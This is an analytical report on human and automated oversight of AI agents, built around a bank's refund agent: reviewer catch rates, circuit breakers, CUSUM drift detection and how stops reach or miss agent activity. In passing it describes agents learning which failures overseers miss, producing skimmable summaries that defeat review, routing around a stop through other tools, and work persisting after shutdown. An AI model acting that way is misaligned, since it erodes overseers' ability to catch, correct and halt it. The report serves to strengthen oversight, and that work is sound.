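Few firms know their reviewers' catch rate. Most know only the override rate, the share of the system's proposals that reviewers reject or change. Anthropic suggests that many Claude Code users approve commands by reflex, since they approve 97% of them, and notes that the same users reject 39% of the plans they are shown. But most commands are harmless and should be approved, and people can reject a plan for many reasons besides danger. The planted commands showed that users were inattentive, which the approval rate couldn't have shown by itself.

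Let q be the share of held refunds that are wrong, d the catch rate and f the share of correct refunds that reviewers wrongly reject. Then:

Override rate = q × d + (1 − q) × f

Very different values can produce the same rejection rate. In each row of the table, the bank's reviewers reject 18 of the day's 600 held refunds, or 3%.

| Situation | Wrong refunds held | Wrong ones rejected | Correct ones rejected | Wrong ones approved |
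|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good agent, careful reviewers | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Faulty agent, inattentive reviewers | 120 | 18 | 0 | 102 |
| Very good agent, confused reviewers | 6 | 3 | 15 | 3 |

A low override rate doesn't show whether a system is accurate or reviewers are missing its errors. Polish job centres once used software to sort unemployed people into categories that determined what help they could get. *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz, 2015) reports that staff changed the software's choice in only 0.58% of cases. It would be remarkable if the software needed so little correction, but the figure alone doesn't rule that out.

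High override rates are just as hard to interpret. For example, prescribing software warns doctors about allergies, drug interactions and doses, and a doctor overrides an alert by prescribing the drug anyway. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs et al., 2006), a research review, found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. Those rates alone don't show that the clinicians were careless, because many of the alerts may not have been worth heeding.

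*Overrides of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alerts in Outpatients* (Nanji et al., 2014) examined whether clinicians were right to override alerts. Clinicians overrode about half of 157,483 alerts, and expert reviewers assessed a sample of those decisions. Clinicians overrode allergy alerts and alerts about patients' kidney function at nearly the same rate (77% and 78%), but the experts judged 92% of the allergy overrides appropriate and only 12% of the kidney ones.

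The Financial Stability Board's June draft sensibly advises firms to investigate both reviewers who approve everything and override patterns that suggest the agent is badly misaligned with its task. An investigation has to include cases with known correct answers. The bank can have a senior colleague decide a sample of approved refunds afresh, or plant errors in the queue. A sudden change in the override rate is still a useful warning, because it means either the agent or the reviewers have changed.

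### Why reviewers miss errors

People miss a larger share of the things they are looking for when those things are rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers look for tools among other objects in artificial images of baggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one in a hundred did. If the agent improved and the share of wrong refunds in the queue fell from 10% to 1%, each reviewer would go from seeing about one wrong refund an hour to about one a day, and would probably miss a larger share of them.

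The same effect is another reason for the bank to choose its triggers well. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* points out that when AI sorts scans by risk, the radiologist's list contains more cancers than usual, which may unconsciously shift her threshold for calling a scan abnormal. If triggers concentrate the errors in the queue, reviewers may catch a larger share of them, though they may also reject more correct refunds.

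Time pressure is harder to separate from other causes. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the hidden fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone on fixing the fault, so the figures don't prove that five more minutes would have revealed it. The number of requests matters too. Ancker and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of Workload, Work Complexity, and Repeated Alerts on Alert Fatigue*, followed 112 primary-care clinicians and found that each additional reminder in a patient's visit cut the likelihood of acceptance by 30%. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study based on interviews and a survey, software practitioners said that how closely they watched an agent depended on their fatigue, the time they had, how risky the task felt and how much they trusted the agent.

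Sometimes the reviewer has no chance of catching the error because the screen doesn't show it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents causing trouble with people's files and found that the user's approval step had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had switched on automatic approval, often to escape hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the request showed a command but not what it would do. A request to run a file called "setup.py" looks routine, for instance, but the file can contain any instructions at all. (In 2022 a Citigroup trader clicked past a pop-up containing 711 warnings, most of them out of view.)

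Even a full description of an action may not be enough to judge it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the necessary information may lie elsewhere, for example in earlier steps that were each acceptable. A reviewer who sees one £80 refund can't know that fifty accounts on the same device have each claimed £80. The hotline staff did well because they had information of their own, which the bank's reviewers also need.

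Reviewers also need to know the work, and they may lose that knowledge if the agent does all of it. *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) compares examinations done without AI at four Polish clinics before and after the clinics introduced it. Doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of these examinations before and 22.4% after. The study did not assign doctors to use AI at random, so something else may have caused the drop. Existing skill does matter, though. Among Dissanayake and colleagues' participants, beginners fixed 17% of the hidden faults and advanced programmers 57%, although the groups had only six and seven people. The bank's first reviewers will have settled disputes by hand for years, but those it hires later may never have done so.

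Finally, approving is usually the easier choice. A reviewer who rejects a refund has to give a reason and may face an angry customer, while a wrong approval usually goes unnoticed. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found in *Accountability and Automation Bias* that volunteers in a flight simulation followed faulty automation less often when they knew they would have to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. The Financial Stability Board's draft recommends performance measures that reward the quality of oversight decisions. This requires someone to check a sample of each reviewer's approvals, because otherwise a manager can measure only speed.

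### Does oversight wear out the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues argue in their position paper that supervising an agent takes attention, judgement and knowledge of the task, and that long use of automation weakens all three. A more capable agent therefore leaves its overseer less prepared for the rare failures that matter most. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in industrial control rooms in 1983 and called it an irony of automation.

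The paper adds that the problem may reinforce itself. Developers often train AI systems on human approval. If tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, training will reward confident summaries that are easy to skim, which make careful review even harder. An agent might also learn which failures its overseers tend not to notice. The paper argues that firms should treat the reviewer's needs as seriously as the agent's abilities, not give up on oversight.

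The paper contains no new data, but other studies support the claim that attention fades within a session. In Anthropic's experiment, testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Some of that drop could be a selection effect, since people who click quickly may see more requests.

The longer-term claim has weaker support. The colonoscopy study fits it, but Dissanayake and colleagues found that people who often used AI agents were no worse at catching hidden faults than people who rarely did. Participants in their experiment also improved, fixing 28% of the faults in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing how their first solutions had done. Practice may explain part of the gain, but the gain suggests that reviewers can get better when they learn about their mistakes, which they never do in most review queues.

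Mitchell and colleagues expect the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent asks her to authorise actions within a longer plan, and that agents are improving faster than research on the people who supervise them. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks waiting will solve the problem, but it is less persuasive when a bank deliberately trains its reviewers and tells them what they missed. The feedback loop is still a hypothesis, and the bank can guard against it fairly easily by never training the agent on approvals that nobody has rechecked.

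### How much the remedies help

One popular remedy is to make reviewers decide before they see the AI's answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this and similar methods on 199 people. The methods reduced reliance on wrong AI advice more than adding an explanation did, but people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped most. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with AI. Those who recorded a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. Deciding first seems to make people more independent of the AI, which helps only if their own judgement is good.

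It also takes time. If it lengthened each review at the bank from four minutes to five, the team could decide only 60 cases an hour, the number that arrives, and the queue would grow without limit. The bank could reserve the method for large refunds and suspected fraud.

Explanations of AI output have helped reviewers catch errors less than hoped. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour and colleagues (2023) asked 457 American clinicians to diagnose short cases. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. Advice from a deliberately biased model lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. When the advice came with images showing which parts of the X-ray had influenced the model, accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, and the difference between the two drops could easily be due to chance. An agent's explanation may simply make a wrong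 answer more persuasive.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the same problem with an AI reviewer. The checking model receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's commentary, because that might lead the checker to a bad decision. When the engineers included the commentary and the results of earlier commands, the checker was worse at spotting actions that went beyond the user's request. The bank's screen could likewise put the customer's claim and the hotel's reply at the top, and show the agent's reasoning only when the reviewer asks for it.

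Some evidence supports rotation, or at least letting people do the task themselves from time to time. *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996) reports that volunteers in a flight simulation were poor at noticing failures in an automated engine monitor, but noticed significantly more after ten minutes of monitoring by hand. It is unclear how long this effect lasts in real work. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants caught 12 of 24 hidden faults immediately after an obvious failure had put them on guard, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The numbers are small, but if alertness fades that fast, a reviewer who settles a few disputes by hand every day may benefit more than one who does so for a week each year.

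A second reviewer helps less than one might expect. *Automation Bias and Errors* (Skitka et al., 2000) found that pairs were just as likely as individuals to follow a faulty instruction or miss an event that the automation hadn't flagged. The pairs worked together, so each person may have relied on the other. Separate reviews should do better, but the gain depends on whether reviewers miss the same errors. Suppose a reviewer catches 75% of the wrong refunds in the half that are easy to spot, and 8% in the half that are hard. One reviewer then catches about 42% overall, and two working separately catch about 55%. If every error were equally hard to spot, two reviewers who each caught 42% would together catch about 66%. Catching 13 more errors in every hundred may be worth doubling the cost of review for a £5,000 refund, but is unlikely to be for an £84 one.

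AI-assisted review has the most impressive figures and the most obvious conflict of interest. In Anthropic's experiment, the automatic check blocked 937 of 1,053 commands by itself. People blocked only six that it let through, so allowing either to block a command would have stopped 943. The company also reports that, among real sessions its safety software had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automatic check contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested. However, users mostly chose their own mode, and an AI model graded the harm.

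An earlier version of the automatic check also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond its instructions. In most of the misses, it detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. Anthropic warned that the check should not replace careful human review where the stakes are high.

Who gets the final say also matters. In one of Yan's groups, a model ran eight of the 18 actions automatically and sent the other ten to the user, including all seven that exceeded the request. Users still approved those seven actions 46% of the time. Flagging an action without giving a reason seems to do little. If the bank uses a second model to check refunds, it should tell the reviewer what the model found, such as a receipt date that doesn't match the claim.

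### Accountability and blame

A bank may have good reasons to keep reviewers even if they catch few errors. A customer whose claim fails can ask a person why, and that person can change the decision. A named reviewer on an approval also gives an examiner somebody to question. In its draft, the Financial Stability Board says that firms and individuals remain ultimately accountable even when machines do most of the monitoring.

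Customers' appeals arguably hold the bank to account better than advance approval does. Errors are probably more common among disputed decisions than in a normal queue, and the customer often supplies facts that the agent never had. But overpaid customers rarely complain, so appeals mainly correct wrong refusals and can't replace a check on outgoing payments.

The main objection is that a reviewer who can't catch the errors still takes the blame for them. Elish (2019) calls this a "moral crumple zone" in the paper of that name. Just as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside, a human operator can absorb the blame for an automated system's failure and protect the system and its makers, even though the operator had little control over what happened. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 policies and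 concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight the policies require, so the requirement gives flawed software a false legitimacy. He proposes that agencies show that their form of oversight works before they rely on it.

This objection seems right about many review queues. Each of the bank's reviewers decides 120 refunds a day, of which 12 are wrong. At a catch rate of 39%, she approves about seven of the wrong ones. If one turns out to be a £5,000 fraud, the bank can name her and show when she approved it, even though she performed as the research would predict.

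But it is an objection to holding people responsible for things they can't control, and the bank can divide responsibility differently. A reviewer can fairly be held responsible for whether she read the evidence and reported her doubts. Responsibility for the team's catch rate should go to the manager who decides how many cases the team gets, how long it has for each and what appears on the screen. If that manager can't give reviewers enough time and evidence to refuse a refund, it would be more honest to let the software release it and to record that decision under the manager's name.

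## What makes a circuit breaker trip

A circuit breaker needs something to count, a limit on that count, and rules for when to block actions and when to allow them again. Software engineers settled these rules years ago, and the bank can copy most of them. Choosing what to count is harder, because the figures available within seconds are weak evidence of whether a refund was right, and better evidence arrives much later.

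### Closed, open and half-open

The standard design has three states. Their names come from electrical breakers, in which a closed circuit lets current flow. Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker pattern*, a guide for programmers, gives the rule for each change:

- Closed: actions pass while software counts recent failures. If the count exceeds a limit within a set period, the breaker opens. The count returns to zero at regular intervals, so a few scattered failures don't add up to a trip.
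- Open: the breaker blocks every action and starts a timer. When the timer runs out, the breaker becomes half-open.
- Half-open: a few actions pass as a trial. After a set number of successes in a row, the breaker closes. A single failure opens it again and restarts the timer.

A breaker that retries too soon can flip back and forth between states. Microsoft suggests starting with a timer of a few seconds and lengthening it to minutes if the fault persists. *Graph-Based Self-Healing Tool Routing for Cost-Efficient LLM Agents* (2026) gives each of an agent's tools its own breaker and brings a recovered tool back gradually over several successful calls, so that a rush of work doesn't make it fail again.

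The timer doesn't suit the dispute agent. It works for network faults because many clear up by themselves, but an agent that overpays because of a bad update will still be overpaying ten minutes later. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), a proposal for controlling large groups of interacting agents, has a better rule. After a halt, full operation resumes only once somebody has classified the anomaly and, if necessary, contained it.

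The half-open trial also needs changing, because a person has to check whether each trial refund is right. If the fault makes 10% of refunds wrong, reviewers must check 29 to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one error. That takes the team of five about 23 minutes. If they catch only 39% of the errors they see, as the programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment did, they must check 76 refunds to have the same chance of catching one, which takes about an hour.

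However, a healthy agent gets 2% of refunds wrong, so a batch of 29 contains at least one error 44% of the time. Under the single-failure rule, the bank would often keep blocking an agent that had recovered. It would do better to reopen the breaker only for the kind of error that caused the trip.

### What the breaker can count

| Signal | What the bank could count | When the figure is available |
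|---|---|---|
| Budget | Money refunded in ten minutes; charges for the AI model | Seconds |
| Repeated failures | Rejected payments; repeated attempts at one dispute | Seconds |
| Policy refusals | Proposals that break a fixed rule | Seconds |
| Unusual behaviour | Average refund; number of steps per dispute | Seconds to minutes |
| Confirmed errors | Wrong refunds that reviewers find | Only after review, so usually hours |
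| A person's order | Nothing | Whenever somebody notices a problem |

Spending against a budget is the simplest signal. *SPOQ* (2026), a design for teams of programming agents, reports that one runaway agent ran up about $15 in model charges before anyone detected it, and estimates that ten or more in parallel could waste over $100 an hour. It recommends a warning at 80% of the budget, a slowdown at 90% and a halt at 100%.

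A budget for refunds is harder to set, because payouts rise on busy days. Suppose the faulty update described earlier doubles the quarter of refunds it affects. The ten-minute total would rise from £15,200 to £19,000, but it would rise by the same amount if there were 25% more disputes. The average refund distinguishes the fault from a busy spell, because it rises from £80 to £100 under the fault and stays at £80 when there are only more disputes. The bank should track both the total and the average, because an agent that pays everyone twice would raise only the total.

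*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), on agents that manage computer networks, treats a budget as a mechanical limit at which the agent must stop, escalate or roll back its work. It lists other reasons to stop, including missing evidence, repeated contradictory observations and a request beyond the agent's permitted autonomy. Most of these reasons apply to a single task. If the hotel's reply is missing, the agent should stop work on that dispute, but the bank has no reason to halt the others. Forty missing replies in ten minutes would give the bank a reason to halt the other disputes too.

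Counting repeated failures is meant to catch loops, which Podala Narasimha considers the most likely harm in practice because they need no attacker. In one example, an agent keeps restarting a program whose real problem is in a database, and each restart makes things worse. The dispute agent might similarly keep resubmitting a refund that the card network rejects. The proposed breaker opens after repeated failed repairs to the same object, or when a change doesn't improve the signal that prompted it. The design is plausible, but the paper reports no measurements of how well it works.

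The bank can count policy refusals almost as they happen. *VeriWeave Govern* (Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya, 2026) measured an average of about 10 milliseconds to match an agent's proposal against policy, verify the evidence and write a log entry. Podala Narasimha regards a spike in refused calls as a strong sign that somebody is manipulating the agent through hidden instructions.

But a spike may also come from a badly written rule. On 150 test cases, Mohsenzadegan and colleagues' system allowed nothing that two human judges would have held back, but it sent 30 cases to review that both judges would have allowed. If the breaker counted escalations as well as refusals, the bank's cautious rules could trip it. An agent that overpays without breaking the fixed rules causes no refusals.

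Unusual behaviour is anything that differs from a baseline. For groups of agents, *Distributional AGI Safety* suggests watching for sudden rises in transactions between agents, one group taking over a resource, or a burst of new tools. A breaker that trips on unusual behaviour can trip because the world has changed, even if the agent is still working correctly. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) proposes separate tests for changes in the data and for loss of performance, with stated error rates for each. If an airline collapses, the first test should alert a manager to the change, but only the second would show whether the agent was handling the resulting claims badly.

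Confirmed errors most closely measure what the bank cares about, but their number depends on the reviewers as well as the agent. In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* (Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues, 2026), staff at two British hospital trusts accepted or rejected an AI system's readings of chest X-rays over three months. Agreement with the AI rose over time at one trust, which the paper interprets as a possible sign of growing automation bias. A breaker that counts rejections would register this rise in agreement as an improvement in the agent. Seeding the review queue with known errors would reveal any fall in the share that reviewers catch.

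Microsoft advises letting an administrator force the breaker open manually, whatever the failure count. A manager at the bank might do this after the agent's provider reports a fault, before any of the bank's own figures change.

### False trips and missed faults

Lowering a circuit breaker's limit stops more real faults but also makes it trip more often on chance variation. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*, a paper on monitoring AI in hospitals, recommends charts that detect important changes as early as possible while keeping the rate of false alarms below a chosen level.

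Suppose people check 100 randomly chosen refunds in each window, and the normal error rate is 2%. If errors are independent, the chance of exactly k errors is:

P(k) = [100! ÷ (k! × (100 − k)!)] × 0.02ᵏ × 0.98¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ

The false-trip rate is the sum of the chances of every count at or above the limit. The same sum, with 0.02 and 0.98 replaced by the figures for a higher error rate, gives the chance of detecting that rate in one window. The third column assumes ten separate windows a day.

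| Trip at | False trips per window | Working days between false trips | Detects a rise to 10% | Detects a rise to 4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 errors | 1.55% | 6.5 | 94% | 21% |
| 7 errors | 0.41% | 25 | 88% | 11% |
| 8 errors | 0.09% | 107 | 79% | 5% |

For large faults, the higher limit looks better. Moving it from 6 to 8 cuts false trips by a factor of about 17, but increases the chance of missing a rise to 10% in one window from 6% to 21%. Most of those misses only delay the trip, since the chance of missing the fault in two windows in a row is about 4%.

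If the agent has two real faults in a year of 250 working days, a limit of 6 adds about 39 false trips, so only about one trip in twenty is real. With a limit of 8, about half are real. At the lower limit, the staff who respond to trips will probably learn to restart the agent without investigating.

A false-trip rate also means little without the number of checks. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026), which tests a language model's output one word fragment at a time, notes that an answer of about 120 fragments has about 120 chances to set off a false alarm. To keep false alarms to 1% of answers, the rate per fragment has to be near 0.01%. If a breaker checked the bank's payouts every minute, or 600 times a day, and each check had an independent 0.1% chance of a false trip, the agent would stop without cause on 45% of days.

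Ten windows a day would require 1,000 checked refunds. At four minutes each, checking them would take 67 hours, or almost seven more reviewers. The 600 held refunds can't be used instead, because one in ten of them is wrong on a normal day. At that rate, a limit of 6 errors would trip the breaker in 94% of windows even when nothing had changed. The bank would need a separate, higher limit for the queue.

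The random sample of ten refunds an hour suggested earlier fills only one window a day. False trips are then rare, about one every 65 working days at a limit of 6, but a fault can run for hours before the count reaches the limit. The bank should therefore rely on the fast signals for sudden faults and use the sample for faults that develop slowly.

### Slow drift

An agent can get worse gradually. In its *Request for Public Comment* on AI-enabled medical devices, the FDA says that changes in data can reduce a system's performance or make it biased, and that users' behaviour and new clinical guidelines can also affect it. It adds that developers evaluate many devices on past data or fixed benchmarks, which aren't designed to predict behaviour in changing conditions. At the bank, customers may learn over time which stories get them refunds.

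Fixed limits are poor at detecting gradual change. Suppose an AI agent's average refund starts at about £80 and grows by 1% a week. A fixed limit of £100 trips only after 23 weeks. A breaker that compares each week with the one before may never trip, although the average refund is 68% higher after a year. Averaging over long periods also delays action. *Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care* (Hubig, Lack and Mansmann, 2020) describes how German regulators compared each hospital's yearly average with a national target. In some cases, a year and a half passed between the event and any intervention.

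The usual remedy is a cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954. It keeps a running score that rises with each error and falls slightly with each correct case:

New score = old score + weight (or zero, if that is negative)

Weight of an error = ln(cₐ ÷ c₀)

Weight of a correct case = ln((1 − cₐ) ÷ (1 − c₀))

c₀ is the normal error rate and cₐ is the lowest rate the bank considers unacceptable. If c₀ is 2% and cₐ is 4%, each error adds 0.69 to the score and each correct refund subtracts 0.021, so it takes about 34 correct refunds to cancel one error. At the normal rate there are 49 correct refunds for every error, so the score keeps falling back to zero. At 4% there are only 24, so the score climbs until it crosses the limit. The test works because it accumulates weak evidence, while a fixed window discards its count and starts again.

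A CUSUM chart detects small rises in the error rate much faster than a fixed window does. If the bank sets the CUSUM limit so that false trips are as rare as with 8 errors per window, the chart needs about 700 checked refunds on average to detect a rise to 4%, according to a standard approximation. The fixed window needs about 2,100. At 100 checked refunds a day, that is 7 working days against 21. For a sudden jump to 10%, the two methods take about equally long. *Interpret a Two Sided CUSUM Chart*, by the statistical software maker JMP, cites a similar result from 1976, in which a CUSUM chart detected a shift of one standard deviation about four times as fast as a chart with fixed limits.

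Raising the CUSUM limit reduces false trips much faster than it delays detection. *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (2025), which applies the test to groups of agents, relies on the classical result that the detection delay grows at most in proportion to the limit. In the bank's case, making false trips seventeen times rarer roughly doubles the delay.

No simple formula gives the right limit, so Hubig and colleagues find it by simulation. They generate 100,000 runs of a process that is working normally, record the highest score in each, and set the limit so that only a chosen share of runs, such as 1%, exceeds it. In their tests, the method worked best with many cases and frequent failures. Hospitals with about seven relevant patients a year usually triggered no alarm within a year, even when their performance had worsened. The bank would have the same difficulty with a rare type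 of dispute or a small group of customers.

*Detecting Performance Drift in AI Models for Medical Image Analysis* (Prathapan, Samala and colleagues, 2026) tested CUSUM on breast-cancer detection software. When performance shifted abruptly by 1.5 standard deviations, CUSUM detected the change within five days on average, with about 293 days between false alarms. Gradual changes are harder to detect. In *Two-Tier Anomaly Detection for V2I Alerting on IoT Vehicle Counts*, a test on road traffic in Kuwait, CUSUM flagged only 47% of the affected hours when traffic fell gradually over six hours. Some of those misses are unavoidable, because the first hours of a slow decline look almost normal.

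CUSUM can also track the agent's outputs without anyone checking whether they are right. Luis and colleagues monitored how often the two X-ray products reported each finding, adjusted for patients' age and sex. They detected few changes, but neither product received an update during the study, so there may have been little to detect. Some of the researchers work for the company that makes the monitoring platform. The bank could track the share of claims that the agent approves in the same way, at almost no cost. This would reveal if the agent started approving a larger share of claims, but not if it approved the same share and chose the wrong ones.

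An attacker may try to stay just below the bank's limit. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) analyses a related test and derives a ceiling on how many extra harmful events can occur before the test raises an alarm. The ceiling grows roughly with the square root of the planned monitoring period, so a patient attacker can still do some harm without being detected.

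The same test's limit on false alarms still holds when errors are not independent, which is useful because disputes often share a cause. But this is true only if the chance of an error in a healthy system never exceeds the reference rate, whatever has happened so far. The bank would therefore have to base the reference rate on its worst hour of normal operation, which would make the test less sensitive.

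### How much harm gets through

The damage before a stop takes effect depends on how fast the agent works as well as how quickly people respond:

Harmful actions = action rate × harmful share × (time to detect + time to decide + time to halt)

The agent pays 19 refunds a minute without review, and under the faulty update 4.75 of them are too large. The table assumes that the halt takes one minute and that a manager needs 15 minutes to look at the figures and decide.

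| How the bank responds | Detect | Decide | Halt | Wrong refunds paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average refund over ten minutes trips the breaker automatically | 10 min | 0 min | 1 min | 52 |
| The same figure alerts a manager, who orders the stop | 10 min | 15 min | 1 min | 124 |
| A manager orders the stop after six errors in the random sample | 144 min | 15 min | 1 min | 760 |

The last row is so much higher because reviewers read only ten sampled refunds an hour, and at an error rate of 25% they need to read about 24 to find six errors. If nobody noticed until the accounts closed at the end of the day, the agent would have overpaid 2,850 customers.

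The bank can also use the formula in reverse. If it can tolerate at most 100 wrong refunds from one fault of this size, it has 21 minutes for all three stages. If a manager takes 15 minutes to decide, six minutes remain for detecting the fault and halting the agent, which is too short for a ten-minute measurement. The bank would have to shorten the measurement, let the breaker trip automatically or slow the agent down.

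The formula gives the number of harmful actions, so the bank should multiply the result by the average loss per action to estimate the harm in money. The formula also assumes the harmful share stays constant, which fits a bad update better than a fault that spreads. With slow drift, the share starts near zero and rises, so multiplying the final share by the whole period overstates the harm.

### Automatic trips and human orders

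Automatic trips are faster than manual ones, and they don't depend on anyone being awake or willing to take the blame for a stop. A manager who halts the agent will see the customers she has delayed, but nobody can show her the overpayments she prevented. She may reasonably wait for more data, and the agent will issue nearly five more wrong refunds for every minute she waits.

People are better than automatic breakers at judging what an alarm means. A manager who has read the news knows why airline claims have doubled, while the breaker only compares a total with a limit. She can also stop the agent because of a problem that nobody thought to measure. Outsiders can also cause automatic trips. Someone who files enough false claims could push the total over its limit and block every honest customer's refund.

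The bank can get much of the benefit of both by letting the breaker slow the agent automatically while a manager decides whether to stop it. Suppose the breaker cuts the agent to a third of its normal speed after ten minutes, and the manager still takes 15 minutes to decide. The number of wrong refunds falls from 124 to about 73. If the alarm is false, about 190 refunds are delayed, compared with 285 under a full stop. *Distributional AGI Safety* recommends a similar progression, from limits on particular fast-moving agents to a pause of all non-essential activity.

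This arrangement suits a moderate rise in the average refund, which often has a harmless cause. If payouts reach three times their normal level, a harmless cause is unlikely and a fault costs much more per minute, so the breaker should stop the agent without waiting for anyone. The bank should set that higher limit in advance, and a manager should be able to order a stop below it without proving that the agent is at fault.

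## What a stop reaches and how work continues

A stop, whether triggered by the circuit breaker or ordered by a manager, can cover anything from one payment tool to every AI system in the bank. A narrow stop may leave the fault running, while a wide one halts work that was going well, and neither cancels actions the agent has already started.

### From a slower agent to a global stop

The table lists the main options from narrow to wide.

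| Step | What ceases | What carries on | Damage it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit the rate | Refunds above the new rate | The fault, more slowly | Delays honest claims along with faulty ones |
| Remove one tool or write permission | Actions through that tool | Reading claims and preparing cases | Unpaid cases pile up |
| Return to an earlier model version | Errors that the update introduced | The agent's normal work | Brings back faults that the update had fixed |
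| Pause one agent or customer group | New actions for that agent or group | Everything else | Some customers get worse service than others |
| Revoke credentials | New requests that need them | Requests that other systems have already accepted | Cuts off other software that shares the credentials |
| Stop every instance | New actions by every copy | Work already handed to other systems | Halts sound work and needs a fallback everywhere |

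A rate limit mainly gives people more time to respond. An agent running the faulty update that overpays partial claims still overpays 95 customers an hour when slowed to a third of its speed.

Removing the permission to pay is often a better first step. The agent can keep collecting receipts and merchants' replies, but no money leaves. The bank has to block every payment route, though. In *The Law of Stop*, a legal study of how institutions halt machines, Perez (2026) warns that an agent's program may retry, substitute another tool or send the task through a different channel. For example, if the dispute agent can also issue goodwill credits, it may pay the customer that way.

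Rolling back to last month's model can fix a fault that began with an update, if the old version is still available. A rollback takes time to reach every copy, so Microsoft's internal standard for responsible AI, as Perez reports, has developers state how long it takes. The old model may also use notes that the newer one saved. If these include a mistaken rule about partial claims, the overpayments may continue.

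Pausing only partial claims would delay 300 customers an hour instead of 1,200. To do this, the bank's software must already be able to tell partial claims from whole ones. It should preferably compare the disputed amount with the original charge, because the agent's own label may be wrong. If the software can't separate the two, the bank will have to pause other claims too. In June 2026 the American government ordered the AI company Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Perez recounts that the company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

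*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a "legal kill switch" for an agent's credentials, the passwords and digital keys that let it use other systems. Revoking one grant of authority would invalidate every credential derived from it, including those of sub-agents (helpers given work by the main agent). Other firms' software would then refuse an agent that kept running. In his submission to the Financial Stability Board, Stephen T asks for a stop with the same scope and a fixed time limit from the decision to full deactivation.

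How quickly revocation takes effect depends on how other systems check access. Many accept an access token, a temporary digital pass, until it expires, without checking whether it has been revoked. If the bank's tokens last an hour, one issued just before the stop could allow 285 more overpayments, compared with about 24 if tokens last five minutes. Short-lived tokens are therefore worth the trouble of renewing them. Each agent should have its own tokens, so that revoking the dispute agent's access doesn't also disconnect the fraud screen.

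A global stop requires a list of where every instance runs. British MPs have proposed going further, with powers to order the shutdown of data centres in an AI emergency, according to A-Team Insight's *Why an AI 'Kill Switch' Is Harder Than It Sounds*. The government has not endorsed the idea, and such a shutdown could also stop trading, settlement and compliance systems.

### Why work can outlive the model

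Suppose the bank's payment system sends refunds in batches every ten minutes, and a manager switches off the model just before a batch leaves. Up to 190 refunds are waiting, about 47 of them too large, and the payment system still sends them all on schedule.

Perez identifies six places to interrupt an agentic system: the model's output, the connections to tools, the server that runs the agent's program, the servers that run the model, the processors and the power supply. Different firms usually control them, and an interruption at any one leaves some activity or effects in place. If the model's servers stop answering, the program can keep running with its earlier instructions still in progress. Cutting the power may destroy the logs that investigators need, and it doesn't recall a payment already sent.

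By the time operators stop an agent, it may have delegated work to sub-agents, scheduled a future action or started a program that runs by itself, as *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) points out in a proposal for shutting down agents under test. If the record of these tasks is incomplete, operators may have to interrupt unrelated work to be sure of stopping them all.

Banks also use software that keeps services running through failures. A program that restarts crashed software treats a manager's shutdown of an agent as another crash and starts a new copy. A-Team Insight adds that traffic may move to another cloud region when one goes down. The stop therefore has to switch off automatic restarts and failover before it shuts down the agent.

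A stop can also miss actions waiting in the review queue. If a reviewer approves a held refund two minutes after the stop, the money may still go out. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), a guide to the software around a model, recommends that a stop withdraw every open approval request and prevent any new tool from starting. It also warns that the software may later mistakenly report the withdrawn request to the model as "denied, do not retry". The bank's agent could then treat the stop as a reviewer's refusal, and the customer could lose her refund.

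A stop can look complete to operators when it isn't. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, describe how the system can acknowledge the cancellation, the local process can exit, and the issuer can revoke the access token while another firm's queue still holds a message that will turn a reservation into a completed action. In their tests, the scheduled action still took effect when they only cancelled the task or only withdrew its authority at the source. The receiving system rejected the action when they added a block there. They used a small test suite of their own, and their guarantee covers only routes that the operator has registered.

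Zhu and Wang's method reports one of three results: the old authority can have no further effect, it still can, or its status is unknown. A timeout counts as unknown, never as success. When the bank measures its time to halt, it should likewise stop timing when the payment system confirms that no refund can leave, not when the manager presses the button.

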